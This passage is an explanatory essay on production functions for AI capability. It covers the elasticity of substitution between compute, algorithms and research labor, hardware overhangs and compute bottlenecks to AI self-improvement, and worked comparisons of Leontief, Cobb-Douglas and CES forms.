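# Complementary and substitutable inputs in production functions for AI capability

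## What a production function for AI capability says

A production function is a formula that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Economists have long written them for farms, factories and whole economies, usually with labor and machinery as the inputs. Some now write them for artificial intelligence, where the output is a model's capability or the pace at which models improve, and the inputs are mostly things AI companies spend money on.

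A production function for AI capability describes how well chips can substitute for better algorithms. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred times the chips it had some years ago and exactly the same algorithms. If chips substitute well, it may already have a far better model, because the extra chips let it train a much bigger one. If they substitute poorly, its model may be only slightly better and many of its chips may add very little, in which case discovering the right algorithm could bring a sudden gain.

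### The inputs

Four inputs matter most. Compute is the processing capacity a laboratory uses to train models, run them and conduct experiments. Data is the text, code, images and feedback from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. Research labor is the work of looking for better methods, which people do and AI systems have begun to do.

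Unlike the other inputs, algorithms can't be counted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures them by their efficiency, defined as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches an old score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. By one simple version of this measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

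The inputs grow at different speeds. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. By one widely used estimate, algorithmic efficiency in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) triples each year, though other estimates are both lower and higher. They found almost no estimates of spending on data. Because the proportions of the inputs are changing, the choice of production function matters a good deal, whereas it would hardly matter if all the inputs grew at the same rate.

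### Substitution and scarcity

The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. For chips, it is how much more capable a model becomes with another thousand chips and the same data, methods and team. Marginal products usually fall as an input becomes plentiful relative to the others, and most disputes about bottlenecks in AI are ultimately about how fast they fall.

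An *isoquant* is the set of input combinations that yield the same output. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that fifty researchers with 20,000 chips would find as large an algorithmic improvement in a year as a hundred researchers with 10,000 chips. Both combinations are then on the same isoquant. A laboratory can substitute between chips and researchers over a wide range if the isoquant bends gently, but not at all if it is L-shaped.

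The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures that bend. John Hicks, a British economist, introduced it in 1932. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs, output held fixed, per one percent change in their relative marginal products. Prices make this easier to picture. Say that researchers' pay rises by one percent relative to the rental price of chips, and a laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible responds by using two percent more chips per researcher. Then σ is 2. If the laboratory leaves the ratio where it was, σ is 0. (Economists also speak of an elasticity without the "of substitution", meaning the percentage change in output from one percent more of a single input. That is a different number, and the literature on AI uses both.)

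Two inputs are *complements* when σ is below 1, so that a fixed amount of one caps what the other can achieve. If every new idea needs a large experiment, and a team can run only ten large experiments a month, hiring more people with ideas soon stops helping. Inputs are *substitutes* when σ is above 1, so that enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. This might happen if researchers could learn the same things from small, well-chosen experiments. In everyday usage, two things are complementary when each makes the other more useful. Chips and researchers are complementary in that sense at almost any value of σ, so it doesn't show whether a fixed amount of one caps what the other can achieve.

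The *binding input* is the one whose increase would raise output most, because the others are plentiful relative to it. For a laboratory that wants a medical model and has full data centers but few medical records, the binding input is data. *Slack*, in the strict sense, is input that could be removed without lowering output, such as chips the laboratory could switch off without making the model worse. In the loose sense, it is input whose marginal product has fallen close to zero, so that switching off the chips would make the model only slightly worse. An *overhang* is a stock of slack input that becomes productive when the binding input becomes less scarce, as those chips would if a better algorithm were found.

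Which input limits progress can depend on the starting conditions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates software improvement and compares it with the compute that power, cooling, networking and buildings can support. With the model's headroom parameter at 8, infrastructure stays ahead of the software. At 0.75, infrastructure becomes the limiting input before the software reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across the board), which delays both AGI and the superhuman stage after it. The difference between these outcomes comes entirely from the headroom values, which are simulation settings rather than measurements.

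Three forms of production function recur in this literature. In the Leontief form, inputs are used in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits output and more of the others adds nothing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is then 0. In the Cobb-Douglas form, σ is 1, and one percent more of an input always raises output by a fixed percentage, regardless of the amounts of the other inputs. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form covers the whole range of σ and includes the other two as limiting cases.

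These forms imply different results for the laboratory with a hundred times the chips. If the Leontief form holds and algorithms are the binding input, the laboratory gains nothing now but may gain enormously when algorithms improve. If the Cobb-Douglas form holds, it already has a better model, and a new algorithm will multiply its output by the same factor as it would have with the old stock of chips. If a CES form with σ between 0 and 1 holds, the laboratory gets some improvement now, and a new algorithm will multiply its output by a larger factor than it would have with the old stock.

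### The software-limited singularity

This puzzle predates large language models. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, held that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Based on this view, he and others forecast that hardware would exceed the brain's processing power at a low price within several decades, that human-level software would probably follow within two decades of that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) took this forecast as their starting point in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*.

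In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of his conference paper with Carl Shulman, Anders Sandberg (2010) identified the middle step as the weak point, because having fast hardware doesn't mean knowing how to write the software. In his reading, better hardware had brought real gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but software improvements had often brought bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and computer science had twenty times as many people, yet machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He attributed this to AI's need for rare insights, which come largely in sequence because experiments take time and the next one often has to wait for the result of the last. He thought ten thousand people working for one year would probably not beat a thousand people working for ten.

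In this argument, what happens next depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware does, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving little spare capacity for further copies, and later growth can be only as fast as growth in the supply of hardware. If software arrives last, hardware will have kept improving for years past the point of human equivalence, so when someone writes the program, its owners can run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that a singularity (here, an explosion of intelligence as AI improves AI) would be fairly gradual if it came early and very sharp if it came late, and that a late but smooth one was hard to argue for coherently.

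The idea spread quickly, and its meaning drifted. Salamon (2011) used it to argue that the first human-level systems might run much faster than humans from the start. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term by the hardware available to run powerful AI systems when the software arrives, while LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post complaining about this ambiguity, reports several definitions collected from friends, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless, and a production function shows why. With good enough methods, human-level AI might need very little hardware, so "enough hardware" means nothing unless we specify the algorithms. The post's own preferred sense is how far the largest training runs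 could quickly grow.

### What the argument assumes

Hardware can pile up without effect only if more of it does little to make up for missing software. This means hardware and software must be complements, with σ below 1, and the most extreme version of the story requires σ close to 0. If σ were above 1, builders would have spent the decades of waiting getting steadily better AI by running mediocre programs on more and more processing power, and there would have been no large stock of useless hardware for a late insight to make useful.

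Sandberg's own evidence does not establish the extreme case. Hardware helped a little in many fields and a lot in a few. This is consistent with a σ that is low but above zero, in which case the overhang is slack in the loose sense only. It is also consistent with a strict Leontief form in which the binding input happened to be hardware in chess and software elsewhere. A list of successes and disappointments is not enough to distinguish between the two.

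Later work often just assumes the answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a model of economic growth under advanced AI, divides all production into hardware (machines, chips and human muscle) and software (human thought and computer programs) and treats the two as complementary. Within software, it treats people and machines as eventually substitutable. These assumptions are consistent because each pair of inputs has its own σ. But an assumption in a growth model is not evidence that a laboratory can't make up for a lack of good algorithms by buying more chips.

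A low σ is also not enough by itself. The hardware has to exist, and a laboratory watching its costs wouldn't buy a hundred times the chips for no gain. In the picture of 2010 the rest of the economy buys the computers for its own reasons, and the owners of the new software take them over; the AI Impacts definition accordingly speaks of hardware that people can divert. Diversion inside one company can certainly be quick. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, which is to say to running models that write code, had grown a hundredfold in six months. (OpenAI gave no starting share, at least in the passage they quote, and those chips had presumably been doing something useful before, so this is a case of compute moving and hardly a case of slack.)

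A sudden jump also requires the software to arrive all at once. If it arrives in many small steps, each step puts a little more of the hardware to work and there is no visible jump. Modern systems take far more compute to train than to run, so a cluster that can barely train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. This gives even a hardware-limited project some sudden capacity. It also undermines the soft, early case, which rests on Sandberg's assumption that an AI at the limit of affordable hardware would leave little room for copies. One reader of the "taboo" post listed this gap between training and running compute as something he used the word "overhang" for.

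### Why the answer matters

The current debate reverses the question of 2010, when hardware was the plentiful input and insight the scarce one. If AI systems can do research, labor becomes plentiful, and compute for experiments may run short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the case on each side. Labor may substitute for compute, because more thought can go into designing and choosing experiments, and small tests can improve large ones. Or the two may be complements, because ideas must eventually be tested in compute-intensive experiments. In that case, Whitfill and Wu expect the process to fizzle, however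 many AI systems do research.

A low elasticity of substitution (σ) therefore supports both the argument for a sudden jump and the argument for a stall. The two arguments differ in which input is the bottleneck and how fast its supply can grow. An insight can spread through a company in a week, whereas a data center takes longer because it needs land, power and construction crews.

Which input is the bottleneck determines how much people outside the laboratories can infer about AI capability from the inputs they can see. They may be able to track chips, electricity and headcount, but a new algorithm may leave no trace. If software is the bottleneck and there is spare hardware, capability can barely change while the number of chips grows, then rise steeply when software improves, even if no chips are added. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes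 the related point that systems that automate AI research might become dramatically more capable through software improvements on existing hardware. Sandberg thought a late, sharp breakthrough would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the systems docile, and the advantage of moving first would tempt people to compromise on safety. He also thought years of disappointing progress would weaken any effort to prepare. He raised the possibility of deliberately slowing hardware improvement, but questioned who would want to do so.

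There is some reason to doubt that overhangs are common. AI Impacts asked in a post whether other technologies had shown them and concluded that they had not. One reader replied that many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if laboratories pause work on their most advanced models. On that view, a pause would itself create an overhang. But if compute is the binding input and a close complement to everything else, chip counts are a fairly good guide to capability as long as laboratories keep building models, because capability can't get far ahead of the supply of chips.

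## Deciding what counts as output and what counts as an input

Compute can limit output in one activity and be plentiful in another, even within a single laboratory. A laboratory trains models and also looks for better ways to train them. Both activities need chips, but their outputs differ, so each has its own production function and elasticities of substitution.

### Training and research

Training turns compute, data and algorithms into a model. Research turns human labor, AI labor and research compute (the compute a laboratory spends on experiments) into better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues join the two in a chain, which in their letters comes to

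Ȧ = f(L, E, K, C, A) and C = g(A, T, D).

The rate at which algorithms improve, Ȧ, depends on people (L), research compute (E) and AI systems that do research. How much those systems contribute depends on how capable they are (C) and how much compute the laboratory uses to run them (K). Ȧ also depends on the current efficiency of the algorithms, A, because past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. Improvements accumulate in A, which combines with training compute (T) and data (D) to produce a model with capabilities C. That model can then do research itself, and the strength of this feedback loop determines whether progress can speed up without more labor or compute.

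The two functions work on different timescales. Extra training compute raises capability once the training run ends. Extra researchers at first change only the rate of improvement, so a laboratory that doubles its research staff has the same algorithms the next day and perhaps noticeably better ones a year later.

The two arguments that rest on a low σ also concern different production functions. The hardware overhang argument depends on the σ between compute and algorithms in training, while the argument that research will stall for lack of experiments depends on the σ between labor and research compute in research. The first σ could be high while the second is low. A laboratory with mediocre algorithms could then get a much better model by training a bigger one, but extra researchers might be nearly useless without more experiments. In that case research would stall for lack of compute,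 but there would be no hardware overhang.

Whitfill and Wu model only the research half. Their equation is Ȧ = θA^φF(E, L)^λ, where E is again research compute. The function F combines compute and labor into a single quantity of research effort, and its σ is the one in dispute. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many people work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, and θ is a scale factor. They count AI labor in human units, as the number of copies of an AI researcher that a laboratory can run, and add it to the human staff. Cunningham and colleagues prefer not to commit to a form for the research function because it depends on how humans and AI systems differ, which they think nobody understands well.

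Some of the compute that improves training therefore belongs in the research function. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. All of this compute counts as E, although its results appear in the training function as a higher A.

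### Choosing a scale for output

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers measure it in several ways. People who study pretraining often use loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Capability can also be measured as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling the efficiency counts the same as doubling the physical compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

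σ is the same on any two output scales that rank models identically. Suppose output is Y = f(X₁, X₂), and we replace Y with Z = h(Y), where h is a smooth function that always rises. Any two combinations of inputs that gave equal Y now give equal Z, so the isoquants keep their shape and only their labels change. The rescaling multiplies both marginal products by the same factor, h′(Y), so their ratio stays the same. σ measures how the ratio of inputs changes with the ratio of marginal products along an isoquant, so it stays the same too. For example, if fifty researchers with 20,000 chips produce as much as a hundred researchers with 10,000, they do so whether output is measured as a saving in training compute or as points on an index.

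The apparent size of a jump in capability can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues define C as the exponential of the ECI and estimate that one percent more training compute raises C by about 6.5 percent. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies C by about 90 (two to the power 6.5) and adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, though both figures describe the same model. They note that the 6.5 depends on their choice of scale, but the strength of their feedback loop doesn't, because another elasticity in the loop changes to offset it.

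This works only when one scale is a true rescaling of the other. A test on which every good model scores 100 percent gives the same score to models that differ, and near its ceiling, adding more of any input seems to make little difference. Two scales may also rank models differently. They then measure different outputs, and σ may differ between them. For example, better post-training (the stages after pretraining) can lengthen a model's time horizon without changing its pretraining loss. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy, and suggest that a shortage of data might hold back only the broad ones.

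Effective compute is the product A × T, so its isoquants are those of a Cobb-Douglas function, with σ between algorithms and training compute equal to 1 by construction. Researchers who measure output this way therefore can't test whether the two are complements. The 6.5 above carries over from training compute to algorithms only under the same assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against that assumption from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that pretraining algorithms had improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

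Jumps are best stated in years of prior trend, meaning the time the earlier trend would have taken to cover the same distance. If a model released today reaches the level that the trend line would have reached in two years, it is two years ahead in ECI points and two years ahead in their exponential. (This holds if the analyst converts the trend line along with the data. Fitting a new straight line on each scale will give different extrapolations.)

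How many years of progress a discovery represents depends on which trend it is measured against. Suppose a discovery makes training nine times as efficient overnight. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that equals two years of algorithmic progress. But training compute has also been growing four- to fivefold a year, so effective compute has been growing twelve- to fifteenfold, and the discovery puts the next model only about ten months ahead of the existing trend. Ten months is the better figure for a claim about capability. The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all training methods together, and at tenfold the discovery equals slightly less than a year of algorithmic progress.

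### Inputs that can be stored

Only an input that keeps can form an overhang. Chips, data and published ideas keep, whereas researcher hours and chip hours do not.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips with nothing useful to run for a year, until someone finds the missing algorithm. The laboratory is then in the same position as one that installed the same chips yesterday. The overhang is the stock of idle chips, and finding the algorithm suddenly raises the rate of useful work. The laboratory can't use the past year's idle chip hours later, so a longer wait makes the overhang larger only if it keeps buying chips.

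Data and ideas are different because using them doesn't exhaust them. Text collected five years ago is still available in full to any number of training runs. Ideas can become less useful, though. Whitfill and Wu remark that algorithms that suited GPT-2 might suit GPT-4 badly, so the quality of a laboratory's algorithms probably depreciates somewhat as its training runs grow. They leave this depreciation out of their equation.

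Research staff are like chips in that their unused hours are lost. A team waiting for computing time can start as soon as it gets some, but it can't recover the hours it spent waiting. It can use those hours to make something that lasts, such as designs for experiments, and a large stock of good untested designs would be a real overhang. Compute can likewise be used to make synthetic data (training material that a model generates). The same distinction applies to AI labor, since a trained model lasts but the hours its copies could have worked last month are gone. When Cunningham and colleagues add economic growth to their model, they let T, E and K accumulate along with algorithms and data, which makes sense if T, E and K stand for computing capacity and not for hours used.

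The stock may also belong to someone else. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI has also estimated that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A laboratory with enough money could divert a lot of this hardware, but most of it presumably has paying users already, so it shouldn't all be counted as spare capacity.

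### How laboratories divide their compute

A chip can serve as T one day, E the next and K the day after. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its stock-market filing, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The division still matters because, if a laboratory minimizes its costs, an input's share of research spending measures how responsive research is to that input. If research compute takes 60 percent of the budget, one percent more of it raises research effort by about 0.6 percent. Cunningham and colleagues use this relationship to estimate elasticities from accounts.

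Public figures usually divide AI companies' compute spending only into research and development (R&D) and inference, which is the running of finished models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It then estimated that the final training runs, which directly produced released models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost roughly $500 million, or about 10 percent of R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a final run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

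These numbers are rough. The spending totals come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which relied on projections for the last quarter. The $5 billion includes $2 billion of research compute that Epoch inferred from a reported $1 billion by guessing that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong.

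| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

One hypothesis was that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this hypothesis and Z.ai doesn't, but estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, can't settle the question. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose compute is very uncertain. The shares are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

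More recent figures mostly give only the first split. According to Epoch's explorer, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, and R&D's share was higher the year before. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, a category that merges T, E and K. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to K.

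In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures to help the public follow AI development. Its snapshot covers one week in July, when 6 percent of R&D compute went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This figure divides compute by purpose, but a production function needs it divided by activity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for generating synthetic data and only 5 to 10 percent for running the AI researchers. Nobody outside the laboratories can check these projections yet.

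### Errors in counting inputs

It is easy to count the same compute twice. A rented chip appears in both its owner's total and its user's, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) keeps compute used separate from compute owned. Compute spent running a coding model for researchers is AI labor, so it shouldn't also appear under research compute. If a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, the total should include the base model's training only once, as it does in Denain and Wu's estimates. An analyst who uses effective compute in the training function and also adds algorithms as a separate input counts the algorithms twice.

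Compute labeled as training can also include more than the final training runs of released models. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of the training compute of released models for every company and year. But Epoch estimates that only about a sixth of what OpenAI labeled training went to final runs, and that the rest of its R&D compute was about nine times as large as those runs. That ratio is about 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. A constant error wouldn't affect their estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

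Headcount is a poor measure of research labor. The counts Whitfill and Wu use don't separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff, which is a problem unless the mix stays constant. If a company grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 as it builds a sales force, while its researchers go from 500 to 1,000, its headcount triples but its research labor only doubles. Headcount also leaves out AI labor, which Whitfill and Wu assume was zero before 2025, although they call 2024 borderline.

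Differences in input quality are harder to correct for. Epoch AI points out that some training techniques yield more capability per unit of compute than others, so equal amounts of compute need not be equal inputs. Better data can also be mistaken for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, including better filtering of training data.

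For AI labor, the correction could be very large. Cunningham and colleagues multiply inference compute by C^γ, with γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A given amount of inference compute therefore does 11 times as much research work with the newer model as with the older one if γ is 0.15, and about 120 times as much if γ is 0.3. Even this range is uncertain, because it comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

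## Choosing between Leontief, Cobb-Douglas and CES forms

After choosing the output and counting the inputs, an analyst needs a formula that relates them. Let K be research compute (K is economists' usual letter for capital; Whitfill and Wu use E), L be human and artificial research labor combined, and Y be the resulting research effort. If L grows a thousandfold and K stays constant, the increase in Y ranges from zero to several hundredfold, depending on which of the formulas below is used.

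### The three formulas

The Leontief form, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, is

Y = min(K/a, L/b).

The symbol "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets. One unit of output needs *a* units of compute and *b* units of labor. Suppose an experiment takes 1,000 chip hours and 20 researcher hours. A laboratory with 50,000 chip hours and 2,000 researcher hours can run min(50, 100) = 50 experiments, and half of its researchers' time goes unused.

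The Cobb-Douglas form, which the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas published in 1928, is

Y = K^α L^(1−α).

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. One percent more compute raises output by about α percent, and one percent more labor raises it by about 1−α percent. If α is 0.5 and a laboratory quadruples its labor while keeping its compute the same, its output doubles.

The CES form is

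Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The CES form raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average with weights α and 1−α, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ. The substitution parameter ρ can be any number up to 1. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ), so the inputs are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive.

Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces its introduction to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow, though Solow had already used a version in 1956. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, credits the 1961 paper with making the form popular. Arrow and his coauthors compared industries across countries with different wages. If the CES form holds and markets are competitive, a wage that is one percent higher goes with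 output per worker that is σ percent higher, so a comparison of this kind gives an estimate of σ. (They wrote the exponents with a minus sign. In papers that follow them, a positive ρ means complements.)

The weight α in the CES form depends on the units of the inputs. The usual remedy is to measure inputs and output relative to their amounts at a starting date, so that K, L and Y all equal 1 on that date. For a laboratory that minimizes its costs, α is then compute's share of research spending on that date. The numerical examples below use this convention.

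### How CES turns into the other forms

At ρ = 1, the formula becomes the weighted sum αK + (1−α)L, so the inputs are perfect substitutes. The rate at which one replaces the other is constant along the isoquant, which makes σ infinite (HET Website, *The Elasticity of Substitution*).

At ρ = 0 the formula breaks down, because 1/ρ has no value there, but it has a limit as ρ approaches 0. Take logarithms:

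ln Y = (1/ρ) ln[αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ].

When ρ is close to zero, K^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln K and L^ρ approximately 1 + ρ ln L. The bracketed term in the CES form, αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ, is then about 1 + ρ[α ln K + (1−α) ln L]. The logarithm of 1 plus a small number is roughly that number, so taking the logarithm of the bracketed term and dividing by ρ leaves α ln K + (1−α) ln L, which is the logarithm of the Cobb-Douglas form.

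For ρ going to minus infinity, suppose K is the smaller input and take it outside the bracket:

Y = K[α + (1−α)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When compute K is smaller than labor L, L/K is greater than 1, so (L/K)^ρ approaches 0 as ρ goes to negative infinity. CES output Y is then approximately K times α^(1/ρ), where α is the weight on compute. Because 1/ρ goes to 0, α^(1/ρ) goes to 1, and Y approaches K, the smaller of the two inputs, regardless of the weights. This is the Leontief form with a and b both equal to 1. Measuring compute in units of a and labor in units of b gives the general version.

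### Output ceilings

Now hold compute at 1 and let labor grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, since a large number raised to a negative power is small. The labor term drops out of the CES formula, and output approaches

α^(1/ρ).

No amount of labor can raise output above this ceiling. The ceiling is 2 when α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, so a laboratory with unlimited researchers and its original compute would get just under twice its original research effort. If labor is fixed and compute grows, the ceiling is (1−α)^(1/ρ). Tom Davidson's table of maximum research speeds, covered below with the estimates of σ, uses the same calculation.

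In the Cobb-Douglas form, extra labor always raises output, and output has no ceiling. With K fixed at 1, output is L^(1−α), which passes any given level if L is large enough, though progress may be very slow.

| Form | σ | Shape of the isoquant | Marginal product of labor as L grows | Ceiling with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief (a = b = 1) | 0 | L-shaped | Zero once L exceeds K | 1 |
| CES, ρ below 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Smooth curve with a minimum requirement for each input | Falls toward zero, eventually in proportion to L^(−1/σ) | α^(1/ρ) |
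| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | Smooth curve that approaches both axes without touching them | Falls toward zero in proportion to L^(−α) | None |
| CES, ρ between 0 and 1 | Above 1 | Smooth curve that meets both axes | Falls toward (1−α)^(1/ρ), which is above zero | None |
| Perfect substitutes | Infinite | Straight line | Constant at 1−α | None |

When an isoquant meets an axis, a laboratory can reach that level of output using only one input. For AI research with σ above 1, this means enough thinking could replace experiments altogether. Few people would defend that literally, but a functional form can be reasonably accurate over the relevant range of inputs even if its implications at the extremes are absurd.

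The next table gives output with compute at 1 and α at 0.5.

| σ | ρ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |
| Infinite | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 | None |

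The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. It is 16 at σ = 0.8, 512 at 0.9 and more than 500,000 at 0.95. An estimate of "0.9, give or take 0.05" would therefore leave the ceiling almost entirely unknown. But approaching a high ceiling takes an enormous increase in labor. At σ = 0.9, a laboratory would need about seven billion times its original labor to get halfway to 512. A thousandfold increase raises output only to 17, compared with 32 under Cobb-Douglas. For any increase in labor that is likely soon, σ = 0.9 behaves much more like 1 than like 0.5, although both sides of the bottleneck debate sometimes argue as if the important question were whether σ is above or below 1.

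Close to the starting point, Cobb-Douglas and CES with σ at 0.5 give similar output. Doubling labor raises output to 1.41 times its starting level under Cobb-Douglas and 1.33 times under CES, a gap of 6 percent that errors in headcount could easily hide. Increasing labor a hundredfold raises output to 10 times its starting level under Cobb-Douglas but only 2 times under CES. So if a laboratory's ratio of labor to compute never changed much, its past records may fit either form, even though the two forms predict very different output in a future where AI systems supply the labor.

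### Another meaning of "complements"

Under Cobb-Douglas, more of one input raises the marginal product of the other. With α at 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles the extra output from one more researcher. Some writers call the inputs complements for this reason, even though σ is 1.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models of AI and growth, use "complements" in two senses. They first call capital and labor complements because each raises the other's marginal product. Later they define gross complements as inputs with σ below 1, and elsewhere "(weakly) gross complements" also includes the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ equals 1. Other economists instead call inputs in that case "relative substitutes".

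The first sense can't settle a dispute about bottlenecks, because it fits almost any value of σ. In the example above, quadrupling compute raises the marginal product of labor by 156 percent if σ is 0.5, by 100 percent if σ is 1 and by 50 percent if σ is 2. It rises in all three cases, but it has a ceiling only when σ is 0.5. When a paper calls compute and labor complements, it is worth checking whether the paper gives a value for σ or ρ, or at least claims that output levels off.

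### Returns to scale

Substitution concerns the proportions of the inputs. Returns to scale concern what happens when all of them grow together. In the CES and Cobb-Douglas formulas above, doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Research may not work like that, since two teams may make the same discovery. The usual fix is one more exponent:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(λ/ρ).

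Doubling both inputs now multiplies output by 2^λ. Whitfill and Wu's equation includes the same λ, and Trammell and Korinek also keep it separate from ρ in their version for research. Unlike Whitfill and Wu, they allow λ above 1, to cover research in which people make each other more productive. Changing λ changes the output level of each isoquant but not its shape, so σ stays the same.

A λ below 1 lowers an existing ceiling. With σ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, for example, a λ of 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 16 to 4. Under Cobb-Douglas, a λ below 1 doesn't create a ceiling. Output grows more slowly but still without limit.

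Crowding among researchers is easy to mistake for a compute bottleneck. If a laboratory multiplies its labor by 100 and leaves compute unchanged, a Cobb-Douglas function with α and λ both at 0.5 gives about 3.2 times the output. A CES function with σ at two-thirds and constant returns to scale gives 3.3, a difference too small to measure in practice. With a millionfold increase in labor, Cobb-Douglas gives 32, while CES gives just under its limit of 4. Increasing both inputs also distinguishes the two functions. With 100 times the labor and 100 times the compute, Cobb-Douglas gives 10 times the output and CES gives 100. Disappointing results from adding researchers are therefore not enough, by themselves, to show that compute is the bottleneck, because the researchers may be getting in each other's way.

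### More than two inputs

The simplest way to extend the CES formula to three inputs is to add a third term with its own weight. This forces every pair of inputs to have the same σ, which is hard to accept when the inputs are human researchers, AI researchers and compute. People and AI systems may be able to do much of each other's work even if both need compute to run experiments.

A *nested* CES function gets around this by combining two of the inputs first and then combining the result with the third. Let H be human labor and M be AI labor:

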